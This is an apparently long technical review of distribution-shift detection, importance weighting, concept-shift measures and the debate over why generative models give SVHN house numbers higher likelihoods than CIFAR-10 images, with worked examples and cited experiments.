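Pullu, Arslan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Marginal Monitoring*, repeated many of the *Failing Loudly* experiments. When they added noise to every new image, the median p-value of the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test fell below 0.05 with a batch of 50. With noise in half of the images, the test needed a batch of 200. With noise in a tenth of them, a batch of 1,000 was too small, but 10,000, the next size they tried, was enough.

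The pattern fits a calculation. If only a share s of the new inputs has changed, the gap between the distributions is proportional to s. Chance differences are proportional to one over the square root of the batch size, so the batch needed to detect the shift grows roughly as 1/s². If 50 inputs are enough when all of them have changed, about 200 are needed when half have changed and about 5,000 when a tenth have.

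Detection also depends on the kind of shift. The same test never reliably detected adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to fool a classifier, at any batch size. Almansour and Tonguz found that a given test's detection rate on aerial photographs also varied with the network that supplied the features and with the new data set. The window size needed may therefore differ from one system to another.

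Rabanser and colleagues got their best results by testing the softmax outputs of an already trained classifier instead of the raw pixels. This reduces thousands of features to one per class. But many different images produce the same outputs, so the test misses a shift that leaves the outputs unchanged. Rabanser and colleagues expect such shifts to be rare unless someone is trying to cause them.

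A test can also correctly detect a shift that is of no use to the people running it. Pullu and colleagues tested several methods on a table of 137.5 million rows from Trendyol, a Turkish online retailer. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test signalled a shift in every batch, including those the team had not altered. The table had columns of identifiers, whose values differed between the reference rows and the later rows because of how the team had sampled the rows. These differences were real but unrelated to the changes the team wanted to find.

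Rabanser and colleagues suggest testing whether a shift is harmful by training a second classifier to tell new inputs from training inputs. An expert labels the inputs that this classifier most confidently identifies as new, and the operator checks the original classifier against those labels. This works without overlap because it collects new labels. But it examines the most unusual inputs, so the error rate it finds may be much higher than the rate for the whole batch.

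### Importance weighting

Predicting the new error rate without new labels is harder. The usual method, importance weighting, assumes that the inputs change but the labels that go with a given input do not. Let L(x) be the classifier's average loss on inputs equal to x. This function is then the same for both distributions, and

E_new[loss] = ∫ L·q dμ = ∫ L·(q/p)·p dμ = E_train[(q/p)·loss]

An analyst can therefore estimate the new loss from old records by multiplying each record's loss by the density ratio q/p. A developer can also train a model to minimise this weighted loss. In *Double Debiased Covariate Shift Adaptation Robust to Density-Ratio Estimation* (2024), Kato, Matsui and Inokuchi trace this approach to a 2000 paper by Hidetoshi Shimodaira.

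For example, suppose 80% of the training patients are young and 20% are old, and a diagnostic model errs on 5% of the young and 20% of the old. Its training error is 8%. If the new patients are 40% young and 60% old, the density ratios are 0.5 and 3, and the weighted error is

0.8 × 0.5 × 5% + 0.2 × 3 × 20% = 14%

This is the correct error rate for the new patients.

The middle step of the derivation multiplies and divides by p, which is impossible where p is zero, so any new inputs there drop out of the weighted average. The formula holds for every loss only if the new distribution is absolutely continuous with respect to the training distribution, meaning that any set with zero training probability also has zero probability under the new distribution, which overlap alone does not guarantee.

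In the running example, the density ratio is 1 between 0.8 and 1, and 0 at every other training input. Suppose the classifier errs on 10% of inputs in the shared interval. The weighted error is 0.2 × 10% = 2%, which covers only a fifth of the new inputs. The rest lie above 1, where the error rate could be anything from 0 to 100%, so the total error on new inputs could be between 2% and 82%. More training data would make the 10% figure more precise, but the range of possible total errors would still be 80 percentage points wide.

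The density ratio should average 1 over the training data, but here it averages 0.2. Analysts can easily miss the gap because they often rescale their weights to average 1, which here would give an estimated error rate of 10%. That is correct for the shared interval but does not account for the other 80% of new inputs.

Authors in this field often use "overlap" for a stronger condition. Kato and colleagues, for example, assume that the density ratio stays below a fixed number and call this overlap between the supports.

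### When the density ratio is unbounded

Even when the formula holds exactly, a sample may be too small to use it. A common rule of thumb is that n weighted records are worth about n/E_train[(q/p)²] unweighted ones. The table applies this rule to 10,000 training records, where N(m, 1) is a Gaussian with mean m and standard deviation 1.

| Training inputs | New inputs | New inputs covered | Largest density ratio | Worth of 10,000 records |
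|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even on [0, 1] | Even on [0.8, 1] | 100% | 5 | 2,000 |
| N(0, 1) | N(0.5, 1) | 100% | Unbounded | 7,800 |
| N(0, 1) | N(2, 1) | 100% | Unbounded | 180 |
| N(0, 1) | N(3, 1) | 100% | Unbounded | 1 |

In the last row, half of the new inputs exceed 3, but only about 13 of the 10,000 training inputs do, so the estimate depends almost entirely on those few records. The second row shows that an unbounded ratio isn't always a problem, because its large values can be rare enough to do the estimate little harm.

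In practice the analyst must also estimate the ratio. One way is to train a classifier to distinguish training inputs from new ones, using equal numbers of each. Its ideal output is the probability c(x) = q/(p + q) that an input x is new, and the density ratio is then c/(1 − c). If the classifier separates the two samples perfectly, the shift is easy to detect, but the weights can't correct for it because every training input gets a weight of zero.

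Where c is close to 1, a small error in it causes a large error in the ratio. *Unbounded Density Ratio Estimation and Its Application to Covariate Shift Adaptation* deals with this in three steps. The first step estimates a relative density ratio, which compares the new distribution with a mixture of the two. For an equal mixture this is

φ = q / (½p + ½q)

and it never exceeds 2, however large q/p becomes. The second step caps the estimate slightly below 2. The third step converts it back with q/p = φ/(2 − φ). The cap is necessary because a φ of 1.98 corresponds to a ratio of 99, and a φ of 1.99 to a ratio of 199.

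The paper proves that the method's error shrinks at a near-optimal rate if φ is smooth enough and the average of (q/p)^m over the training distribution is finite for some m above 2. In one of its examples, training inputs are spread evenly over [0, 1] and new inputs have density −log x, which grows without limit near zero. The average of the squared ratio is 2, and the averages of all higher powers are also finite. The condition on the ratio fails for two Gaussians with the same mean when the new one has twice the variance, even though each is absolutely continuous with respect to the other.

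No such method can make up for missing coverage. In the running example, φ equals 2 everywhere above 1, so the capped ratio there is a large finite number. But no training input lies above 1, so no record receives that weight.

Xu, Yu and Huang (2025), in *Estimating Unbounded Density Ratios*, also assume absolute continuity, but they allow inputs as well as ratios to be unbounded. In their simplest example, the training density is e^(−x) and the new density is x·e^(−x) for positive x, so the ratio is x itself. They prove that a neural network can estimate such ratios with a mean squared error that shrinks roughly as

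n^(−2b/(d + 2b))

where n is the number of inputs in each sample, d is the number of dimensions and b measures how smooth the ratio is. This is close to the best possible rate, but it is slow in high dimensions. With b = 2, halving the error takes about 2.4 times as much data in one dimension and about 67 million times as much in 100.

Capping the weights directly is a simpler remedy. In *Nonparametric Goodness-of-fit Testing under Covariate Shift*, Hou and Xia (2026) simulated training inputs centred on −1 and new inputs centred on 1, with |x| as the function to learn. Over 200 repetitions, capping made the error on the new distribution much less variable. Capping also introduces a bias, because the new inputs that most need extra weight get too little.

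The same example shows why a good fit on the training distribution is weak evidence that a function is correct on the new one. The line y = −x matches |x| exactly near −1, but at 1 it gives −1 instead of 1. Hou and Xia therefore build a test for whether a proposed function is correct on the new distribution, using only labels from the training distribution. Their theory requires absolute continuity and a known density ratio.

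### Can a good model replace the weights?

Reweighting isn't always necessary for training a model. Kato and colleagues point out that if the model can represent the true relation between inputs and labels, the same parameters are best for both distributions. Weights matter when the model is too simple to represent that relation, because improving its accuracy on some inputs can then reduce its accuracy on others.

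Suppose the label is x², training inputs cover [0, 1] evenly, and new inputs cover [0.8, 1]. The best straight line for the training inputs predicts 0.83 at x = 1, where the correct answer is 1. After reweighting the training inputs to match the new ones, the best line predicts 0.99. A quadratic model learns the relation exactly with or without weights.

Xu and colleagues extend this to flexible models whose error on the training distribution goes to zero. If the density ratio never exceeds B, then

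E_new[error²] = E_train[(q/p)·error²] ≤ B·E_train[error²]

so an unweighted model also succeeds on the new distribution. If the ratio is unbounded but large values are exponentially rare, the bound grows only by a factor of about log N for N labelled records. For two Gaussians with different means the factor is larger, but it still grows more slowly than any power of N. In their simulations, unweighted models sometimes did better than weighted ones, even when the weighted ones used the true ratio.

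This weakens the argument for weights more than the argument for coverage. The equation above is the importance-weighting formula, which fails if some new inputs have zero training probability. A quadratic model trained on [0, 1] predicts x² correctly at 1.8, while the reweighted line predicts 2.4 instead of 3.2. But an analyst with data only from [0, 1] can't check whether the relation remains quadratic beyond 1. A correct assumption about the relation's form can replace coverage, but the analyst may get no warning if the assumption is wrong.

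Kato and colleagues propose a method that combines weights with a second model, f, which predicts the labels. The method first estimates the loss on the new inputs, using f's predictions in place of the missing labels. It then corrects this estimate with weighted training records, whose real labels are known. As the amount of data grows, the method finds the best parameters if either the density ratio or f is accurate, a property called double robustness. For new inputs outside the training distribution, there are no training records to correct the estimate, so it depends entirely on f.

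### Measuring concept shift

Measuring concept shift, the change that importance weighting rules out, requires labels from both distributions.

A change in the rule for the labels is straightforward to detect if the distribution of inputs stays the same. Pullu and colleagues ran several tests on 20 artificial data streams in which the rule changed at known times but the distribution of inputs did not. Tests that examined one input feature at a time detected nothing in four of the five families of streams. The MMD tests, which compared inputs and labels together, detected the change in all five.

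In a similar experiment, the Trendyol team left the inputs alone and changed between 5% and 10% of the values of an artificial label. A version of MMD that is fast enough for millions of rows signalled a shift in 80.4% of the affected batches and 3.2% of the unaffected ones. When the team changed fewer than 0.6% of the labels, the method could not reliably tell the two kinds of batch apart. Part of the signal may have come from a change in how common positive labels were.

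If the inputs change too, such a test can detect a difference without showing whether it comes from the inputs or the labels. In the earlier hospital example, an analyst can check the labels directly only for patients whose ages appear in both groups.

A common measure of concept shift is the average difference between the old labelling rule f_train and the new rule f_new. The average can run over the new inputs or over the training inputs, and the error bound that Chen and Xia use as their baseline takes the smaller of the two:

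min{ E_train|f_train(x) − f_new(x)|, E_new|f_train(x) − f_new(x)| }

Suppose both rules give labels of 0 or 1, and they agree on the shared interval of the running example. The training data don't determine f_train above 1, so the average difference between the rules over new inputs could be anything from 0 to 0.8. The new data don't determine f_new below 0.8, so the average difference over training inputs has the same range. The smaller of the two averages could therefore also be anything from 0 to 0.8.

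One could object that there may still be a fact about what the doctors who labelled the training data would have written for a patient of 75. Chen and Xia accept that the measure works when a researcher knows both rules everywhere, as in a simulation. But with real data, the training records give no evidence for one answer over another.

Causal inference has a matching requirement, known as positivity. To estimate a drug's effect on patients with characteristics x, researchers need both treated and untreated patients of that kind:

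0 < P(treated | x) < 1

If doctors never give a drug to anyone over 70, the records contain no treated patients of that age, and any estimate of the drug's effect on people over 70 is an extrapolation. In distribution shift, the training inputs and the new inputs correspond to the treated and untreated groups. Chen and Xia list positivity, absolute continuity and the support condition for importance weighting as assumptions that rule out this lack of overlap.

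### Comparing nearby inputs instead of identical ones

Chen and Xia propose a measure that doesn't assume overlap. It compares each training input with new inputs close to it, instead of comparing labels at the same input.

The pairs come from optimal transport, which looks for the cheapest way to turn one distribution into another by moving probability. A transport plan γ specifies how much probability moves from each training input x to each new input x′. The covariate shift is the lowest achievable value of

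E_γ[distance(x, x′)] + β·KL(γ | independent pairs)

where KL, the relative entropy, measures how far the plan departs from pairing inputs at random. The number β sets the strength of this second term, which gives the method the name *entropic* optimal transport. The concept shift is then the average distance between the labels at x and the labels at x′, taken over the pairs in the best plan. The calculation uses training labels only at training inputs and new labels only at new inputs, so it never requires a label that the data leave undetermined.

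If β were zero, the measure could still have more than one value. In the running example, several plans have the smallest average distance, 0.8. One moves every training input up by 0.8. Another leaves the shared interval in place and moves everything else up by 1. Suppose that in both populations the label is 1 between 0.8 and 1, and 0 elsewhere. The first plan then gives a concept shift of 0.4, and the second gives 0. With β above zero, only one plan is best, so the measure has a single value.

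A single value doesn't necessarily measure a change in the labeling rule, though. Suppose the label is the length x in both populations, so the rule hasn't changed. The difference between two labels is then the distance between their inputs, which averages at least 0.8 under every plan. The method therefore gives a concept shift of at least 0.8. When two populations lie apart, the method can't distinguish a new rule from an old rule that gives different labels in different places.

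Chen and Xia prove that their measure agrees with the usual one when the inputs have not shifted and β is zero. But their proof that the best plan is unique requires β to be positive, so they recommend a small positive value as a compromise.

They use the two quantities to bound the error of a model h on the new distribution:

new error ≤ training error + L_h·L′·(covariate shift) + L·(concept shift)

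L_h limits how quickly the model's output can change with its input. L′ and L limit how quickly the loss can change with the output and with the true label. In the example above, if a model predicts length perfectly and the loss is the absolute error, all three constants are 1. The model makes no errors, but the bound is at least 0 + 0.8 + 0.8 = 1.6. The bound is valid, but it counts the distance between the populations twice.

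The method requires labels for the new inputs. Anyone with those labels can measure the new error directly, so the bound is mainly useful for explaining an error rather than predicting it.

### Estimating the two shifts from samples

The distance measured between samples tends to exceed the true distance between their distributions, especially in high dimensions. Two samples from the same distribution contain different points, so the measured distance between them is above zero even though the true distance is zero. When β is small, this excess shrinks only as N^(−1/d), where N is the sample size and d is the number of dimensions, so halving it in ten dimensions takes about 1,000 times as much data. Chen and Xia split each sample in two, measure the distance between the halves, and use it to correct the distance between the training and new samples. In simulations with up to about 70 dimensions,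 the corrected estimate stayed close to the true value.

The estimate of concept shift has a different bias, caused by noisy labels. In one test, the inputs for both populations came from the same ten-dimensional Gaussian, and the average new label was raised by 1. The method overestimated the shift by 0.14 when the label noise had a standard deviation of 0.5, and by 10.3 when the standard deviation was 10. All the labels moved in the same direction, so differences caused by imperfect pairing mostly cancelled out. The test doesn't show what the method would estimate if the rule relating inputs to labels had stayed the same.

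The theory for this estimate assumes that the labels are bounded, that extreme inputs are very rare, and that the label probabilities change gradually from one input to the next. The choice of β had little effect on the estimate for ColoredMNIST, a set of 70,000 coloured digits whose colours shift between groups. The estimated concept shift rose only from 1.446 to 1.490 as β increased from 0.001 to 0.2.

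Chen and Xia also compared their bound with actual errors on three real tasks. The first used data from a contest to predict the temperature at which mutated enzymes lose their structure, covering about 9,000 mutations from 180 enzyme families. They trained a small network on 60 families and tested it on each of the other 120. The bound was generally just above the actual error, and the concept-shift term was large. They conclude that concept shift explains why contestants struggled with unseen families. But the term would also be large if the same rule held for every family and gave different temperatures for different kinds of enzyme, so the evidence is weaker than it looks. The 60 training families also had the smallest errors in a preliminary run, so the test families were already harder to predict.

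On ColoredMNIST, the bound followed the test error closely as training progressed. The bound was much looser on PACS, a set of 9,991 images in styles such as photographs and sketches, but it still rose and fell with the error.

Their last experiment compared the new bound with the baseline on simulated data, where both labelling rules are known everywhere. The new bound was tighter than the baseline, by a margin that grew with the shift. But both input distributions were Gaussians, which have positive density everywhere, so the usual measure of concept shift was well defined throughout. The experiment therefore doesn't test the case that motivated the new bound, where coverage is missing.

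## Do the standard image data sets overlap?

Nobody knows the true densities of real photographs, so researchers disagree about whether the image data sets used to test detectors overlap. The disagreement grew out of a puzzle about CIFAR-10, which contains 60,000 small photographs of animals and vehicles, and SVHN, which contains images of house numbers from Google Street View.

### House numbers that outscore animals

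A generative model trained on ID images learns a density, which researchers usually call the likelihood, and an obvious way to detect OOD images is to reject those with low likelihood. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) trained a Glow model on CIFAR-10 and found that it gave images of house numbers higher likelihoods than new CIFAR-10 photographs.

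The likelihoods are in bits per dimension, which is −log₂ p(x) divided by the number of pixel values, here 3,072. A lower figure means a higher likelihood. The average was 3.46 for new CIFAR-10 photographs and 2.39 for SVHN house numbers. The gap is about 1.07 bits per pixel value, so a typical house number received a density about 10⁹⁹⁴ times as high as a typical photograph.

The same thing happened with a model trained on the clothing pictures of Fashion-MNIST, which gave handwritten digits higher likelihoods than clothing. It also happened with variational autoencoders and with PixelCNN, which predicts each pixel from the ones before it. Averaging five Glow models didn't help, and the gap was there throughout training. But the effect ran in only one direction, since a model trained on SVHN gave CIFAR-10 photographs lower likelihoods than SVHN images. Images of a single colour had the highest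 likelihoods, at 0.59 bits per dimension.

Nalisnick and colleagues concluded that SVHN "sits inside of" CIFAR-10. The two data sets have similar average pixel values, but SVHN varies less around them. They approximated the log-density of a simplified version of Glow by a quadratic function around the shared average. This function curves downwards, so SVHN scores higher because it is less spread out. Making images greyer raised their likelihoods, as the approximation predicts.

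This accounts for the model's behaviour but doesn't show whether house numbers really have a high density under the CIFAR-10 distribution. Suppose ID points lie on a thin ring in the plane and OOD points lie near its centre. A Gaussian model with the same mean and variance as the ring peaks at the centre, where the true ID density is zero. Now suppose instead that ID points follow a Gaussian in thousands of dimensions. The true density then peaks at the centre, although ID points almost never fall there. OOD points near the centre get the highest likelihoods in both cases, but the model is wrong only in the first. The two main explanations of the puzzle correspond to these two cases.

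### The typical-set explanation

The second case depends on how Gaussians behave in high dimensions. In a standard Gaussian with d dimensions, a random point's squared distance from the origin is the sum of d independent squares, each averaging 1, so it has a mean of d and a standard deviation of √(2d). With 3,072 dimensions, almost every random point lies between 53 and 58 units from the origin. The density is highest at the origin, where it is about 10⁶⁶⁷ times the density at a typical point, but the region near the origin has so little volume that its total probability is negligible.

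The thin shell that contains nearly all the probability is an example of a typical set. The entropy H of a distribution is the average of −log p(x) over its own inputs. A batch of N inputs is typical if its own average is within some small ε of H:

|−(1/N)·(log p(x₁) + … + log p(x_N)) − H| ≤ ε

For a single point from the standard Gaussian, this becomes ½·|‖x‖² − d| ≤ ε, where ‖x‖ is the distance from the origin.

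Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*, conjectured that images of house numbers resemble points near the origin, in that they have a high density under the model but lie outside its typical set. This would explain why a model trained on CIFAR-10 never generates them. A detector should therefore reject likelihoods that are too high as well as too low. Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, applied the same reasoning to the distribution of the ID images, not only to a model of it.

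The 2019 test estimates H from the training images and chooses ε from ID images held back from training. With a Glow model trained on CIFAR-10, it flagged 42% of pairs of SVHN images and every batch of ten, with a false-alarm rate of about 1%. But it flagged only about 20% of batches of 150 images from CIFAR-100, a related collection with 100 classes. When Nalisnick and colleagues trained Glow on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs, CIFAR-10 images and faces had almost the same distribution of likelihoods, so no test based on likelihood alone could have separated them reliably.

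Wang and colleagues reproduced the puzzle with a simpler model, a single Gaussian with the mean and covariance of CIFAR-10. Its likelihoods had an AUC of 0.02 against SVHN, meaning they ranked nearly every pair of CIFAR-10 and SVHN images the wrong way round, so the puzzle isn't peculiar to neural networks. The same Gaussian gave an AUC of 0.95 with a test that predicts each pixel value from the earlier ones and checks whether the prediction errors are correlated, as they tend to be for OOD images. Wang and colleagues infer that bad likelihood rankings don't prove that a model is badly calibrated. But a Gaussian describes photographs poorly, so the experiment doesn't rule out estimation error.

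### The estimation-error explanation

Zhang and colleagues hold that a model trained on CIFAR-10 is wrong if it gives a house number a high density. They would not expect a house number to appear among CIFAR-10 images even in an infinite sample, so they consider it reasonable to assume that the two distributions have disjoint supports. If so, the true ID density of a house number is zero.

They reject the typical-set explanation partly because it implies that the two distributions overlap. If house numbers have a high density under the true CIFAR-10 distribution, they have positive probability under both distributions, which is enough for overlap because digital images come from a finite list. No detector can then be perfect, and a worse model may detect better than an exact one. Their Glow experiment, described earlier, gives an example of a worse model detecting better. On test images from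 the original model, the less accurate copy needed 3.67 bits per dimension, compared with 3.45 for the original, yet it was better at detecting celebrity faces.

These consequences are odd, but they don't refute the typical-set explanation. The Glow experiment treats a model as the true distribution and uses faces, so it gives no direct evidence about CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Overlap also need not cause noticeable errors. Suppose ID and OOD inputs follow Gaussians in 3,072 dimensions with the same centre and standard deviations of 1 and 0.5. ID points lie about 55 units from the centre and OOD points about 28. The ID density is higher at essentially every OOD point than at every ID point, so a detector that uses it has an AUC close to zero. But the two distributions share less than 10⁻¹⁵⁵ of their mass, and a detector that checks the distance from the centre would almost never make a mistake.

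Zhang and colleagues' other objection is that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time and someone tosses it 100 times. The most probable sequence is all heads, but typical sequences have about 75 heads. If we remove a sequence with exactly 75 heads from the typical set and add the all-heads sequence, the set stays the same size and its probability rises, because all heads is about 850 billion times as probable as the sequence it replaced. So the typical set's small size and high probability can't justify rejecting all heads. A belief that OOD sequences are often all heads would justify it, but that is an assumption about the OOD distribution.

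### How a good model can misrank every OOD image

A model that rarely generates house numbers can still be badly wrong about their probability, as a counting example from Zhang and colleagues shows. Suppose there are a million equally likely ID images, each with probability 10⁻⁶, and 10,000 OOD images that never occur in the ID distribution. A model spreads 99% of its probability evenly over the ID images and 1% evenly over the OOD images. Each OOD image then has probability 10⁻⁶ and each ID image 0.99 × 10⁻⁶, so every OOD image ranks above every ID image.

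The mistake hardly affects the usual measures of quality. The average log-likelihood of ID images falls by 0.01, from about −13.82 to −13.83, and 99% of the images the model generates are still ID. With only 100 OOD images, moving 0.01% of the probability is enough to rank them all above the ID images.

The example works only if there are far fewer OOD images than ID images. Zhang and colleagues think this is plausible for house numbers, since far more pixel combinations form textured pictures than smooth ones. The figures from 2018 allow a rough check. A Glow model trained on SVHN needed 2.06 bits per dimension for new house numbers, suggesting they occupy a volume of about 2^(2.06 × 3,072). The model trained on CIFAR-10 gave them a density of about 2^(−2.39 × 3,072). Multiplying volume by density gives house numbers a total probability of about 10⁻³⁰⁷ under the CIFAR-10 model. That model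 could therefore give house numbers far higher densities than photographs and still, in practice, never generate one. Removing that probability would not measurably change how well the model fits CIFAR-10.

Zhang and colleagues also trained a PixelCNN++ model to give certain OOD images low probabilities, and they report that its likelihoods for ID images stayed high. Kirichenko and colleagues had earlier done something similar with a flow, the kind of model that Glow is. So both kinds of model can fit ID images well while giving those OOD images low probabilities, although ordinary training doesn't produce such fits. The design of the network seems to matter too. Schirrmeister and colleagues replaced Glow's convolutional layers, which process images in small patches, with fully connected ones. This improved detection on the difficult pairs of data sets, even though the model fitted the ID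 images less well.

These results show that the high likelihoods are avoidable, but not that they are wrong. If models that fit photographs about equally well can assign different likelihoods to images of house numbers, then we can't determine the true density of those images from how well a model fits photographs.

Wang and colleagues found a related difficulty in an experiment where they could estimate the true density. They generated 80,000 training images from a variational autoencoder, and made OOD images by setting half of its internal code to zero. These OOD images had higher densities than the ID images. A PixelCNN++ model and an energy-based model trained on those training images also gave the OOD images higher densities on the whole, but the energy-based model's densities for the two groups overlapped much more than they should have. Wang and colleagues concluded that it is hard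 to say whether real OOD images should have higher likelihoods than ID images.

The success of the typicality test doesn't show whether the data sets overlap either. If a model mistakenly gives OOD images very high likelihoods, a test that rejects images with very high likelihoods will detect them, whatever the true densities are.

### Changing the coordinates

Le Lan and Dinh (2020) argue in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection* that low density is a poor sign of an anomaly even when the model is exact, because density depends on how the input is described. Suppose animals have lengths spread evenly between 1 and 2 millimetres, so the density is the same at every length. If a biologist instead records the cube of the length, as a rough measure of volume, the density is four times as high for the shortest animals as for the longest. A density detector now ranks the longest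 animals as the most anomalous, although the animals haven't changed.

The general rule in one dimension, for a reversible change of description f, is

p_new(f(x)) = p_old(x) / |f′(x)|

so stretching a region lowers its density and squeezing it raises its density. In more dimensions, the Jacobian determinant, which measures the local change in volume, replaces f′(x). Le Lan and Dinh prove that if the density is positive throughout a convex region, a suitable change of coordinates can turn it into any continuous score that stays above some positive number. One change makes the density constant, so that neither low density nor the typicality test flags anything. In two or more dimensions, another change leaves the overall distribution exactly as it was but exchanges the densities of two chosen points.

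They also give an example with ordinary pixel colours, in which about 0.1% of pixels are white, 0.01% are a certain dark grey, and the rest are shades close to black. A viewer would pick out the white pixels as anomalies. But the near-black shades occupy a thousand times as much colour space as the white ones, so the two groups have the same density. Both density scoring and the typicality test would flag only the dark grey pixels.

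Zhang and colleagues reply that inputs outside the ID support stay outside it in any coordinates, so an exact model still ranks them last. The coordinate argument is therefore a problem for an exact model only if OOD inputs can fall within the ID support.

Le Lan and Dinh assume that the ID density is positive everywhere. They concede that CIFAR-10 and SVHN could be disjoint, but note that adding even slight Gaussian noise to either data set makes its density positive for all pixel values. They are right, but the resulting overlap can be extremely small. Suppose two images differ by 10 brightness levels in each of their 3,072 pixel values, and we add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of one level to every value. The two resulting distributions share less than 10⁻¹⁶⁰⁰⁰ of their probability mass.

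Their other reason is stronger, at least for practical detectors. Deep density models spread some probability over all possible inputs, so a change of coordinates can alter how a trained model ranks inputs by density, even if the true supports are disjoint. But the argument doesn't fully explain the original puzzle. Le Lan and Dinh acknowledge that it doesn't directly apply to discrete inputs, because relabeling a digital image doesn't change its probability. PixelCNN computes such probabilities, and it also assigned higher ones to house numbers than to in-distribution images.

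The ratio of the ID density to the OOD density doesn't depend on the coordinates, because a change of coordinates divides both densities by the same number. Le Lan and Dinh therefore consider ratios more promising, though a ratio requires an explicit guess about the OOD distribution. Using likelihood alone requires an implicit one. Järve, Haavel and Kull (2025), in *Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, show that likelihood is the best possible score if OOD inputs are uniformly distributed. But inputs that are uniform in length aren't uniform in volume, so this assumption also depends on the coordinates. To test whether pixels were the wrong coordinates, Järve and colleagues trained a diffusion model on an image classifier's internal features instead.

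### Why a finite sample cannot show disjointness

Zhang and colleagues call the assumption of disjoint supports untestable. To see why, suppose the CIFAR-10 distribution is disjoint from the SVHN distribution, and consider a second version of CIFAR-10 that draws a house number from SVHN once in a billion images. The second version overlaps with SVHN, with a shared mass of one billionth. But a sample of 60,000 images from it has only about a 0.006% chance of containing a house number, and otherwise looks exactly like a sample from the first version. Any test on a sample of that size that correctly reports "disjoint" 95% of the time for the first version will therefore wrongly report it at least 94.99% of the time for the second. A test with a larger sample could detect house numbers at that rate, but some lower rate would still be too small to detect.

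"The CIFAR-10 distribution" is also ambiguous, because CIFAR-10 is a fixed list of 60,000 images, and the images alone don't determine which distribution is meant. If it means correctly labelled pictures of the ten kinds of animal and vehicle, then close-ups of house numbers are excluded almost by definition. If it means the process that collected and labelled the pictures, mistakes included, then a close-up of a house number might have a tiny positive probability.

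Data can sometimes prove that two distributions overlap. If exactly the same digital image appears in independent samples from both, it has positive probability under both. But the lack of a shared image is only weak evidence against overlap, because there are so many possible images that even two samples from the same distribution may have none in common.

Data can also put an upper limit on the shared mass, because a detector's two error rates always add up to at least that much. Suppose a classifier trained to tell the two collections apart makes no mistakes on 10,000 new images from each. The shared mass is then below 0.1% with 95% confidence, which for a practical detector is nearly as good as no overlap. However, in Fang and colleagues' impossibility theorems, any positive overlap differs from zero overlap, so whether the theorems apply to a pair like CIFAR-10 and SVHN can depend on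 whether the overlap is exactly zero or just very small, which can't be determined from any sample.

### Evidence from newer models

The puzzle has persisted as models have changed. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) trained flow-matching models, which learn to turn random Gaussian noise into images through a smooth, reversible process. Their detector runs this process backwards, turning each image into 3,072 numbers. For an ID image, these should look like independent draws from a standard Gaussian, so the detector checks whether they have the right distribution and whether they form patterns. The table compares the detector's AUC with those of likelihood and a typicality test for single images.

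| Training images | OOD images | Likelihood | Typicality | Noise test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.790 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.421 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.954 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.656 | 0.986 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.688 | 0.910 |

*LACToS* (2026), which describes a method for finding anomalies within images, cites earlier work as showing that typicality detects OOD images more effectively than likelihood, especially in high dimensions. The table supports this only for the two pairs where likelihood fails badly, and typicality does worse than likelihood on the other three.

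Unlike points from a high-dimensional Gaussian, CIFAR-10 photographs don't have likelihoods that fall in a narrow band. Bomatter and colleagues found that, among the CIFAR-10 and SVHN test images, CIFAR-10 had both the highest and the lowest likelihoods. The typicality test therefore rejected some ordinary CIFAR-10 photographs with plain backgrounds. Wang and colleagues had already pointed out that the theorems they knew of that guarantee a narrow band cover only special families of distributions, which don't describe natural images. The Gaussian shell may therefore be a poor guide to where photographs lie.

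The noise test's success is weak evidence about overlap. If the shared mass is s, the best possible AUC is at most 1 − s²/2, so an AUC of 0.946 means only that s is at most about a third. A low AUC doesn't establish overlap either, because a better detector might separate the same images.

The way researchers prepare images can also make two data sets separable. Bomatter and colleagues describe an experiment in which Heng and colleagues used a diffusion model to distinguish CIFAR-10 from CelebA. The AUC was 0.999 when they enlarged the lower-resolution images, which made them blurry, but 0.502 when they shrank the higher-resolution ones. A detector that responds to blur can separate two data sets even if they show the same kinds of object.

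Li and colleagues found further cases where a better density model made a worse detector. They modelled the features of a classifier trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with one Gaussian per class. As they moved from the fitted covariances to a cruder choice, the model fitted the ID features less well but detection steadily improved. Among flow models trained on CelebA, a better fit didn't consistently help to detect CIFAR-10. A detector based on the training loss of a Diffusion Transformer, a newer kind of image generator, also failed.

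Li and colleagues conclude that measuring an input's density is different from determining whether it is OOD. In principle, this conclusion depends on overlap, since an exact ID density would be a perfect score if the supports were disjoint. In practice it applies either way, because nobody has the exact density. They consider typicality more relevant than density, but add that different notions of typicality can give very different detectors and that the choice between them can be arbitrary.

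Several recent diffusion-based detectors still start from the typical set. *SCOPED* (2025) uses the Gaussian shell to explain why likelihood can fail, and defines OOD points as those that aren't typical. *Scaling Pretrained Representations Enables Label-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Without Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses a statistic that combines the slope and curvature of the log-density. The statistic is about 1 on the Gaussian shell, but for other distributions it can vary within the typical set. The method therefore relies on the observation that ID inputs give consistent values and OOD inputs deviate from them. This pattern would be just as useful if the diffusion model's estimates were simply wrong for OOD inputs.

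## Overlap and the reliability of deployed classifiers

Researchers choose the OOD images in a benchmark, but nobody controls which OOD inputs a classifier receives once it is deployed. If those inputs overlap with the ID inputs, no detector can avoid errors. No finite sample can prove that there is no overlap, though an operator might still hope to rule it out using knowledge of the task.

### Can anyone rule out overlap in advance?

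Yang, Yu and Desell (2025), in *Can We Ignore Labels in Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, argue that almost no real system can rule out inputs whose labels are missing from its training data. Their theorem states that if all possible inputs have at least two different labels between them, and a finite training set is drawn from them at random, then a new random input always has a positive probability of having a label that the training set lacks.

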